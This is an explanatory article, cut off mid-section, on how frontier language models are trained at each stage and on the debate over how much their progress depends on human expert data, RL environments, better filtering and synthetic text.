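# Human data and reinforcement learning environments in the training of frontier language models

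## How language models are trained and where people supply the data

A large language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, each piece a guess at what should follow the text so far. The most capable ones, called frontier models, come from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They can answer questions, prove theorems and work on software for hours at a stretch. These abilities come almost entirely from training rather than hand-written rules. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, so that its output fits the training data better.

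Most of the human data used to train language models is text that people wrote for another purpose, such as encyclopedia articles or forum posts. A much smaller part comes from people whom AI companies pay to write example answers, rate a model's answers or design tasks for it. Much of the remaining training data is synthetic, meaning that models generated it.

The leading companies publish little about how they train their models, so the clearest view comes from open projects. One of the fullest accounts is *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence documents six models along with their data and code. This section uses the largest, the flagship, as its main example.

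A language model might be asked to fix a bug in a small open-source library for handling dates, where a user has complained that one function returns the wrong weekday for 29 February. The model has to find the faulty line, change it and check that nothing else broke. A model that can do this has learned parts of the skill at several stages of its training.

### Pretraining

The first stage is by far the largest. Software splits an enormous body of text into tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, while a rare word may be split into several. The model reads a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the actual next token. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token.

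For the date library, this means the model has seen a vast number of source files, some of which handle leap years, along with documentation and forum threads where programmers complain about this sort of bug. The K2 Team drew on web crawls, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, scientific papers, court records and patents. It also generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it worked solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Web text made up about 37 percent of the tokens, and ordinary source code 13 percent, in the mixture that the final recipe was derived from.

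The flagship trained on 15.1 trillion tokens at this stage. Nvidia used 20 trillion for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and filtered and synthetic web text made up about half of the first 15 trillion. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller open model trained on up to 5.9 trillion. For frontier models there are only estimates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the figure between tens and hundreds of trillions in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast).

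Researchers measure training computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*) that Anthropic's Mythos took a little over 1,000 times more. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per token for each parameter in use. The K2-Horizon flagship uses about 23.6 billion parameters on each token, so its pretraining comes to roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about seven times as much as GPT-3 and, if Greenblatt's estimate is right, less than a hundredth as much as Mythos. The open recipes show how the stages work but are a poor guide to how much computation the largest companies use for each one.

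Pretraining produces a base model. A base model of the GPT-3 era, given the complaint about 29 February, might well have continued with a second complaint, since that could plausibly come next in a text. The distinction between base models and models trained to follow instructions is less clear now, because developers mix worked problems and instruction-style text into pretraining.

### Mid-training

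Base models are trained on a great deal of code but very few records of people working on it. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that pretraining text also usually contains almost no records of agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a command line. The natural records of software work, such as whole repositories with their histories, often run to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, while K2-Horizon's pretraining used sequences of about 8,000.

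Mid-training fills this gap by continuing next-token prediction on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of data. The flagship was trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, and the maximum length of text it could process at once grew to 512,000 tokens. Other developers use less data. Ettinger and colleagues used 100 billion tokens, plus up to 100 billion more for long documents, while coding models such as Cursor's Composer 2 are trained on hundreds of billions. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes one model whose mid-training mixture was still 60 percent ordinary pretraining text.

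When a programmer repairs the date function in a public repository, the code-hosting site GitHub keeps the proposed change, which programmers call a pull request. It contains a description, the discussion, and the lines before and after, but not the programmer's private reasoning. To create the new material, the K2 Team gave about 21 million pull requests to another company's model, Qwen3.5, and had it write the missing thoughts about what the task was and why the developer made each edit. This produced 14.6 million documents, totaling 181 billion tokens, in which all the code is real and only the thoughts are synthetic.

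The team then had a model rewrite pull requests as assignments ("the weekday is wrong for 29 February, please fix it"). Qwen3.5 attempted them in a sandbox, an isolated computer holding the repository as it stood before the human fix. A trajectory is the ordered record of every command, file edit and test result in such an attempt. The team collected 2.3 million trajectories, totalling 70 billion tokens, without checking whether the solutions were right. The team believed that even a failed attempt teaches useful habits, such as exploring the repository and recovering from errors.

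The model also learned some useless habits from these trajectories. In all of them, the repository was in a folder named /workspace, and the model kept looking for that folder when the code was somewhere else. The pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, fell by 40 percent in evaluations that moved the repository, and the team had to vary the folder names in later data.

The human data here came mostly from programmers who were fixing their own software and weren't thinking about training a model. No AI company commissioned their work, but all of these documents and assignments start from it.

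### Supervised fine-tuning

The stages after mid-training are called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples of the behaviour its developers want. For the date library, an example would be a complete session in which someone reads the complaint, reproduces the error, edits the function, runs the tests and reports back.

People wrote such examples for the early chat models, and companies still pay for successful examples that a person has verified, which the industry calls gold trajectories. But in the open recipes, a stronger model now produces most of the examples. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. The K2 Team took its SFT examples mainly from two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and trained its flagship model on 330 billion tokens at this stage. For the last 50 billion, the team replayed only the trajectories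 that had reached a correct result.

Distillation makes it hard to tell how much paid human work a model depends on. If Kimi K3's developers bought expert examples, some of what those experts taught presumably reached K2-Horizon through distillation, but counting K2-Horizon's own data would not reveal it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a way to score attempts, whereas imitation needs a good example to copy. In RL, the model tries a task many times, and the training program makes the behaviour in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Each complete attempt is called a rollout.

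Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business for the research group Epoch AI, use almost the same example to explain RL environments and tasks. The RL environment is the software setting in which the model acts, here an operating system, some tools and the repository. The task is an instruction to reach a goal in that setting ("fix the bug") and a grader that scores the result. For the date library, the grader runs a set of tests, including one that checks the weekday given for 29 February.

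K2-Horizon's builders again started from pull requests. They took the repository as it was before the fix, had a model write the instruction, and used a software agent to set up the sandbox and tests. They accepted an environment only if its tests failed on the old code and passed with the human programmer's fix. About 64,000 environments passed, and the team kept the 38,000 it rated highest for RL. The flagship model had no separate RL run for coding, though smaller models in the family did. The flagship's RL covered search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions, which included admitting ignorance.

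RL starts from far fewer examples than pretraining. The flagship's office-work run used 5,600 tasks, its reasoning run 7,500, and its instruction run 15,000 prompts. RL still takes a lot of compute because the model generates so much text while attempting the tasks. In the office-work run, each parameter update used 2,048 rollouts that averaged between 27,000 and 36,000 tokens, or well over 50 million tokens per update.

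Paid human work supplies only a small share of the data in this recipe. The reasoning tasks came mainly from public datasets and research papers, with some from outside vendors. Frontier companies appear to buy far more. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in *The Information* that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year.

Developers run the stages in different orders. Ettinger and colleagues did SFT first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then RL. The K2 Team did RL first on its flagship model, then used SFT to fix weaknesses found in testing. *Olmo 3* reports about 47 days of pretraining and mid-training for its 32-billion-parameter model, and 9 days for everything after. Frontier companies have been increasing the compute they use for RL since 2024, so that ratio probably doesn't hold for them.

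### How the sources of data changed, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, when GPT-3 was released, language models were trained overwhelmingly on text from the web and from books. Paid workers became prominent with chat models. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of the field, highlights OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, which used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make a model follow instructions. In RLHF, workers compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as scores for reinforcement learning. ChatGPT brought the method to the general public in November 2022.

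This created steady demand for raters, and the quality of the labels depended on who the raters were. Contrary Research's profile of the data company Surge AI describes how Surge rechecked a Google dataset of Reddit posts that workers in India had labeled by emotion. Surge judged 30 percent of the labels badly wrong. For example, the sarcastic post "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" was labeled as love. Surge sells better labels, so it had an incentive to find errors, but this label is clearly wrong. More skilled raters were also paid more. Many of Surge's competitors pay workers in poorer countries about $5 an hour, according to Contrary Research, while in August 2026 Surge's own subsidiary advertised $25 to $50 for general work and $75 to $150 for engineers, lawyers, doctors and finance specialists.

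OpenAI's o1, released in full in December 2024, changed the basis for the scores. OpenAI trained it with RL on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on a more recent open model, gives an example. A program compares each mathematical answer with the known one. It also runs each piece of code against test cases and gives a reward only if every test passes. No one has to read the answers, but someone has to supply each problem and a way to check it, which can then be used to score any number of attempts.

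Mathematics and code were the easy cases, but Barber and Denain found that demand had since spread to office work, such as updating customer records, filing expense reports and building a pivot table in a copy of Excel. Vendors build imitation websites and business software for models to practise in, and companies that once sold mainly labels, such as Surge, Mercor and Turing, now sell environments as well. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a recent example, covers separate RL runs on software engineering, charts and documents, and tool use inside a simulated company. In most of those runs the model had up to 258,048 tokens of context, enough to hold a long working session.

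Developers kept using the older data sources as they added new ones. Web text still makes up a large part of pretraining data. Nvidia trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) first with verifiable rewards, then on software tasks, and then with RLHF to improve how it interacts with users. For the successor in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia used verifiable rewards and human-feedback rewards at the same time, with 16 rollouts per task.

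### The dispute over expert data

Patel and Greenblatt disagree about how much of the recent progress in AI came from the people who write the examples, tasks and rubrics (lists of criteria for scoring an answer). In June 2026 Patel argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI has improved mainly through more and better data, and that this requires enormous amounts of expert data (human data commissioned from people with professional skill) in every field a model is to master. On the same podcast in August, Greenblatt argued that paid experts matter somewhat, but that better methods, more compute and the labour of AI systems themselves matter far more. If Patel is right, models can't gain a new skill until enough people have demonstrated it and worked out how to grade it, and AI systems that take over AI research would face the same delay.

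## What it means for a model to depend on human data

Patel and Greenblatt both accept that language models learned a great deal from people. They disagree about something narrower, yet "AI depends on human data" can describe the point they share as well as the one they dispute. People use the phrase for at least four claims:

- Origin: the capability traces back to material that people made.
- Necessity: the model could not have reached the capability without that material.
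- Marginal value: more human data now would speed up progress noticeably.
- Bottleneck: progress stops if the supply of human data stops growing.

### How the claims come apart

The board game Go shows that a skill first learned from human data may not require that data. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning to predict the moves of human players and then improved by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a successor, AlphaGo Zero, that never saw a human game. It began with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

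The team also trained an identical network only to predict human experts' moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within 24 hours. Human games were therefore useful early on but not necessary, so one of the four claims can be true without the one before it.

An input can also be necessary even if more of it would add nothing. AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go, but a second copy of them would have been useless. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt guessed that AI companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5 percent of GDP, yet the economy would stop without it. That is a good argument that a cheap input can be necessary, but it doesn't establish the value of an extra barrel. Greenblatt's claim was about the amount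 of data. He thinks losing the last two doublings of expert data, or three quarters of what companies have, would make no huge difference.

Claims that human data is necessary should also specify the period they cover. Patel argued that in 2022 it would have been very difficult to make GPT-3.5 better at coding without human experts. That is plausible, since the models of the time could give little help with building environments. Greenblatt argues that since 2024, environments have improved mainly because researchers learned which ones to build and had AI systems do much of the building. Patel and Greenblatt could both be right, since they are discussing different periods.

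*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives an example of data that has marginal value without being a bottleneck. Forethought argues that AI progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more high-quality web text, but that the overall pace kept up because companies had found new techniques such as RL. Forethought calls anything that slows progress a "bottleneck", while the term is used here only for something that stops it.

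The blogger willdepue comes close to the strict claim in *A Stargate for Data*, arguing that the speed at which AI automates the economy depends directly on how fast companies can collect data about it. Much of what workers know exists only in private files or in their heads, and no improvement in learning methods can extract data that doesn't exist. This argument is strong for something like the undocumented habits of one factory, but much weaker for mathematics or programming, where public material is plentiful. Even in the factory, a model might learn on the job, as a new employee does. Greenblatt expects future models to do this at the chipmaker TSMC, in which case nobody would have to collect the data before training.

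### The existing stock and the yearly flow

Human data has two very different supplies, the text that people have already written and the data that companies commission each year. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the indexed web, the pages a search engine covers, held about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They expected this stock to grow by between 0 and 10 percent a year, while training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. The largest training sets then held around 10 trillion tokens.

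Companies could not buy a replacement for that. A token is about 0.8 of a word, so 10 trillion tokens is 8 trillion words. If people wrote 1,000 words an hour for $25 an hour, the bottom of the range that Surge's subsidiary advertised, the text would cost $200 billion. By willdepue's estimate, companies spend roughly $7 billion a year on data vendors in total. Commissioned data is therefore worth buying only if each item teaches a model enough, or if the model can practise on it often enough, to justify the price.

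This explains how two people can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. One thinks of the trillions of tokens of web text and concludes that the model is made of human data, while the other reads the company's accounts and finds that human data is a small expense. Both are correct, because the stock was mostly free. Claims about origin and necessity are usually about the stock, whereas Patel and Greenblatt argue mainly about the flow.

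### Buying data and studying data

A company can improve its data without buying any. OpenWebText, a collection from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections such as FineWeb start from crawls of the whole web and use better filters. Greenblatt counts this change as an algorithmic improvement. Researchers can choose a filter by training small models on differently filtered text and seeing which model does best, which requires computing power but no expert writing. Greenblatt said that paid experts had contributed very little to better pretraining data, and Patel agreed only "partially".

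In a later experiment published on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Patel and a collaborator compared public data collections from 2019 to 2025. The data had improved a lot over that period, but the underlying supply had stayed much the same. Most of the collections were selected from the same archive, Common Crawl, and the write-up describes this as "consumption of a finite stock".

That supports Greenblatt on marginal value, at least for pretraining, but it does not change the data's origin, since the filtered pages are still human writing. The filter behind OpenWebText even used human judgement, in the form of unpaid Reddit votes. Human data is also different from human labour. Someone may be well paid to spend a year designing a better filter, but the model never trains on anything that person wrote.

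### Four hard cases

Systems that learn a game from its rules are the strongest counterexample to the claim that AI always needs human examples. Silver and colleagues listed all the knowledge of Go that people gave AlphaGo Zero: the rules, a scoring method, the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues stopped using rotations and reflections and applied the method to other games. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. It also discovered the 12 most common human openings on its own.

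People had supplied the game and the definition of winning, but no examples of good play. Generating more games required only computation, so human data wasn't a bottleneck either. Human games might not have helped anyway. AlphaGo Master, which had nearly the same design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, lost their match 89 to 11. This isn't a clean test, because Master also used hand-designed features.

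The result is hard to carry over to language. The rules of Go determine who won a game, but no such rules determine how good a legal brief is. Developers have also tried self-play with language models, but usually with models already trained on human text.

A public code repository that software turns into an environment is almost the opposite case. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on another open model, describes a method that produced more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages and is much like K2-Horizon's.

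These environments plainly come from human work, but they required no commissioned data. It is less certain whether a model needs such repositories to learn to fix bugs, since it might learn the same skill from bugs that another model planted.

Distillation is harder to classify because it can pass on what experts taught the first model, which makes the data human in origin, but less directly. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, makes the stronger claim that synthetic data in general still depends on people for facts. A model can produce endless examples of summaries, which help another model learn what a summary looks like, but the facts in them have to keep coming from people.

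This argument seems right for facts about the world. If a town elects a new mayor, no amount of generated text will reveal the mayor's name. But the argument is wrong for anything a computer can work out and check, and AI systems have already found mathematical results that were in no human text. Rogers partly allows for this in the longer version on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, which limits the argument to subjects where human knowledge is a big part of what the model has to learn, as opposed to pure logic or physics. With that exception, the argument is that human data is necessary in some fields. It doesn't show that companies need to commission much more of it in the others.

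The last case is a grader that a model writes from a human principle. Suppose a person writes one sentence that says a good answer admits what the writer doesn't know. A model turns the sentence into a separate rubric for each of 10,000 questions, and another model scores the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers by a list of written principles, is an early, related method.

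The only newly commissioned human data in this example is one sentence. Everything else comes from the existing stock of human text, from which the models learned what admitting ignorance looks like. A second sentence on the same theme would probably add little, but a few hundred human checks on whether the scores were sensible might add much more, so the marginal value depends on which human data the company buys next. The original sentence also contains a decision about how the model should behave. The company can't get that decision from more web text, although a model could propose one.

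### Have environments replaced human data?

RL environments are now central to training and have in some ways replaced human data, but it does not follow that people no longer matter. In coding and mathematics, models since o1 have broadly learned less from copying examples and more from scored attempts. AI companies have also partly moved from buying labels to buying environments, though often from the same sellers. A founder told Barber and Denain that the main value of data companies such as Mercor and Surge is that "they have the guys", meaning that they can quickly find people to write tasks.

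Barber and Denain describe an environment that copies Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. Airbnb's designers invented the original site, but someone had to build the copy, fill it with listings, write the instruction and work out the right answer. A model can do several of these jobs, though the company may still need people for others. For example, if every attempt at a task fails, one way to check whether the task is possible is to have a person try it without seeing the answer.

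These contributions are much smaller than the text a model generates during training, but token counts are a poor measure of how much the model depends on people. If a person entered the wrong price in the Airbnb answer key, the grader would mark every correct attempt as a failure.

Barber and Denain call the creation of tasks and environments a key bottleneck. Their interviewees mostly struggled with management. One founder said it was harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. If that is typical, better quality control could speed up progress with the same number of experts.

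Some environments also draw on existing human work by asking a model to rebuild complex software that people wrote. Forethought argues that this source of difficult tasks will run out once models write better software than people have. Models would then have to invent harder tasks from scratch. Forethought expects this to slow progress without stopping it, and notes that human experts already build environments that teach models to do better than any human example. If so, human data has marginal value today but is not a bottleneck in the strict sense.

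### Greenblatt's two pipelines

Greenblatt suggested a thought experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast to separate the contribution of experts from that of methods. In it, Anthropic's Mythos 5 builds two post-training pipelines, both with access to the text of the internet. The first uses the best current methods and a tiny amount of work from human experts, while the second uses 2024 methods and an enormous amount of expert work. Greenblatt expects the first pipeline to do quite well.

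The experiment tests the marginal value of newly commissioned expert data compared with better methods. It can't test origin, or whether the stock of human text is necessary, because both pipelines get that text.

Even as a test of marginal value, the comparison is imperfect because it changes both the methods and the number of experts. If the pipeline with few experts won easily, that would show that two years of research had helped more than many experts did, but those experts might still have improved the current methods a great deal. Testing that would require running the current methods twice, once with few experts and once with many. Greenblatt's separate estimate is closer to this. He thinks progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company's spending on expert-made data stayed at about $100 million a year.

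Greenblatt himself called the experiment "a bit messy" because it is unclear whether Mythos could produce a model more capable than itself, and he said the choice of model to post-train would need some thought. Mythos has presumably learned from years of expert data, and it could pass on what it learned through the tasks it writes and the answers it approves. If the new model only matched Mythos, the pipeline might have needed few experts because it was reusing the work of earlier ones. A new model that clearly beat Mythos would be much better evidence that few experts are needed.

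A model that had never learned from paid experts could do the job instead, but it would probably be much worse at building a pipeline, so the result would understate what current methods can do.

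## Human text and synthetic text in pretraining

Greenblatt's two pipelines are a thought experiment about post-training. For pretraining, Patel ran a real experiment with Jerry Han, a college student, and published it on the Dwarkesh Podcast website on 8 September 2026. They compared public data collections to find out how much of the progress between 2019 and 2025 came from better training text and how much from better models.

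### Seven recipes and seven collections of text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe for training a model and one public collection of text. A recipe covers everything except the text, including the layout of the network, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and settings such as the size of each adjustment. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb, whose makers used a trained classifier to pick pages from crawls of the whole web. Patel and Han could pair any recipe with any collection, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text or the reverse, to see whether newer recipes or newer text helped more.

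Patel and Han scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests, instead of using loss, the usual measure of pretraining. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is a poor measure here because a model is better at predicting text that resembles its training data.

They then converted the scores into compute multipliers. If a model needs 10¹⁹ FLOP to reach a score with the old text and only 10¹⁸ with the new text, the new text has a multiplier of 10. At the largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 had a multiplier of 12.0 and the improvement in recipes had a multiplier of 3.7.

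At a slightly smaller budget, Patel and Han trained a model on all 49 combinations of recipe and collection. Adding a fixed number of points for the recipe to a fixed number for the collection explained 88 percent of the variance in the models' scores, so a better collection helped by about the same amount whichever recipe used it. The other 12 percent includes ordinary noise, since they ran each combination only once.

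The gains look less independent when measured in compute. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 cut the compute needed by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. That is not much more than the 12-fold cut from better text alone, and well below the 44-fold cut that two fully independent gains would have produced.

The largest of these runs used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/30,000 of the computation used to train GPT-3. By the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with some 300 million parameters on 6 billion tokens of text, so even OpenWebText, with 9 billion tokens, was probably big enough. The experiment therefore measured the quality of the text but showed little about the value of having more of it. K2-Horizon's flagship would have needed about 1,700 passes through OpenWebText to fill its pretraining.

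Patel and Han give reasons why text quality might matter less in a large model. A large model has more capacity than a small one, so it can train on many bad pages and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a large model would have to repeat many times. The most valuable changes to training recipes may be those that keep a run stable across thousands of chips, which don't help a small run. The ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 could therefore easily be different for frontier models.

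The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a text collection, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because much of the Pile is code, patents and scientific papers, which help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The Pile might well do better than OpenWebText on a programming test.

The experiment didn't test text from paid experts, methods of generating synthetic text or newly collected sources. Patel had argued that expert data drives progress, but a large gain from better selection of web pages is no evidence for that.

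### Is better filtering data or research?

Greenblatt counts better filtering as research, so the 12-fold result doesn't contradict him. When Patel asked him to predict the result, he also noted that more people now post on the internet, so there is more to collect. He expects this to matter quite a bit less than better crawling and filtering. Patel and Han accept that automated researchers might be able to find improvements of this kind by trial and error.

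The term "algorithmic progress" has the same problem. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes splits it into five parts: the core learning algorithm, methods for handling long inputs, tuning for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as RLHF that add abilities rather than save compute. Byrnes thinks the core algorithm has become less than 10 times more efficient since 2018, not counting the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use.

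As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 for GPT-2. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, hardware tuning for 2.5 and better data for 8. He chose these numbers so that they would multiply to 600, and he says he has never trained a language model. Still, his factors of 8 for data and 5 for algorithms are fairly close to Patel and Han's 12.0 and 3.7, which came seven months later.

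Byrnes's data category includes paid expert writing, distillation and filtering. This suits his purpose, but it groups together the things Patel and Greenblatt disagree about.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would bring a million-fold gain, yet the two models are fairly similar in design. Ho suspects that most of the gain came from better data. He credits this argument to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), which counts paid expert data among the causes.

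Ho's other explanation is that some inventions save more compute the larger the model gets. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models of old and new designs. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Gundlach's team could account for a 3,360-fold gain, mostly from the switch to Transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. That leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, which might come from better data. But the 3,360-fold figure relies on a very long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million parameters.

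Gundlach and colleagues ran no data experiments of their own. They cite a large comparison in which most older web collections were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, while a newer one, DCLM, had a claimed 10-fold gain. Patel and Han's 12-fold gain looks more plausible compared with DCLM's gain than with the factor of 3, and UltraFineWeb is newer than DCLM.

Besides filtering, developers can get better text without paying anyone to write it by using existing sources such as scanned books. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a passage, with about a tenth of the compute. The reply cited this as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much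 book text, presumably from Google's scanned books. Nobody has tested which explanation is right. If Byrnes is right, the gain came from human writing that other developers didn't have and couldn't have obtained by filtering.

### How models write pretraining text

Most synthetic pretraining text starts from a real page. Suppose a forum post explains, in a rambling way, that 1900 was not a leap year because a century year has to be divisible by 400. A developer can give this post to a language model, called the generator, with one of several instructions. If the instruction is to rephrase, the output might be a tidy paragraph in the style of an encyclopedia. If it is to write questions, the output might be a list of questions and answers, or a word problem such as how many leap years there were between 1890 and 1910. (There were four: 1892, 1896, 1904 and 1908.)

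The generator may also add something that wasn't in the post, such as the steps for solving the word problem. A student model that later trains on this text learns partly from the forum user and partly from the generator. Learning from the generator is distillation. Training on a synthetic textbook is nearly all distillation, because the generator gets only a topic or an outline and writes the chapter from that.

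Software then filters the generated text. It might discard documents that are too short or too repetitive, or that a classifier rates as poor. For mathematics and code, it can sometimes check the answer as well.

Developers now generate synthetic text for pretraining on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion tokens of rephrased web pages and 800 billion tokens of code.

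The instruction used to rewrite web text makes a big difference to how well the result works as training data. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) rewrote the same web pages in many formats and trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on each version, mixed half and half with real text. The best ordinary web collection, DCLM, gave an average score of 13.8 across 12 tests. Rewriting the pages as mathematics problems gave 15.3, as tables 14.8 and as lists of frequently asked questions 14.5, while an encyclopedia-style paraphrase gave only 13.1.

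Some of that improvement may come from practice with the test format. Training on tables with a question attached raised the student model's score on one reading-comprehension test by almost 19 points, but slightly lowered its score on HellaSwag. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking data that matches the test format for data that is better in general.

More surprisingly, the generator didn't have to be large. A version of Google's Gemma with 1 billion parameters produced better mathematics text than one with 27 billion (15.3 against 14.8), so the gain evidently doesn't depend on copying a much more capable model. The student may still have learned from the generator, since even the small generators had trained on far more text than the 21 billion tokens the student saw.

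Consistently formatted synthetic text can be worse for training. Models trained on mathematics documents written by the small open model SmolLM2 did better than those trained on documents from Alibaba's Qwen 3. This was despite the fact that, in a sample of 1,000 documents, Qwen 3 always supplied both a problem and a solution, while SmolLM2 gave a complete solution only 68 percent of the time. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 documents from Qwen 3 began with the word "Problem", while SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen's repetitiveness "template collapse" and think variety mattered more than following the instruction exactly.

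SmolLM2 generated a collection of 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours of chip time. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $44,000, whereas paying writers $25 per 1,000 words for the same amount of text would cost nearly $10 billion. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because SmolLM2 worked from human-written web pages and the writers would presumably have no source text.

### Why models degrade on their own output

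In 2023 and 2024, several papers warned that training on synthetic text could ruin models. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for the damage that occurs when each model in a series trains on the output of the one before. In experiments with a small model and a collection of children's stories, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues found that even 1 percent synthetic data could cause collapse.

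Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact. If a model learns this frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 texts, the chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on those texts never sees the fact, and neither does any model after it. Rare things disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform. Each model also makes its own mistakes, which its successors learn.

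The argument that models will collapse holds only if developers discard the real text each time they train on a new batch of synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add each new batch of synthetic data to it.

Fitting a straight line to noisy points shows why keeping the earlier data works. Suppose a line fitted to one batch of real points has an average squared error of 1. Each later round generates a new batch of points from the latest line, adds fresh noise and fits a new line. If only the latest batch is kept, every round adds 1 to the squared error, which reaches 10 after ten rounds. If all the earlier batches are kept, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its noise has a tenth of the effect on the line and adds only a hundredth to the squared error. The total error is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9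 + 1/16 and so on, which never goes above 1.65 however many rounds are run.

An error of 1.65 is still worse than 1, so in this simple case synthetic data does limited harm and has no benefit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly reports that when all data is kept, too much synthetic data can make the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

Synthetic pretraining text can do better than that for reasons the line-fitting example leaves out. A rephrased page carries information from a real page, so the obscure fact has a good chance of surviving. Filters remove some of the mistakes. The generator has also usually learned from more text than the student will see. Some evidence suggests that a model can gain even from training on the output of an equally capable model. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), distilling a model with 300 million parameters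 into a new model of the same design lowered the loss.

The old warnings still apply to careless use of synthetic text, and developers don't control everything that gets into a web crawl. The Pew Research Center cites a 2026 study that put AI text at 35 percent of newly published material on the web. This text seems to be adding to the existing stock more than replacing it, since the older archives still exist and people choose at least some of what they publish. But a developer who trained only on recent pages would lose the protection the archives provide.

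### How much synthetic text to mix in

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) is the most thorough test of mixtures of real and synthetic text. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbooks. They trained models on real text alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures with 33 or 67 percent synthetic text, then measured the loss on ordinary English text from many sources.

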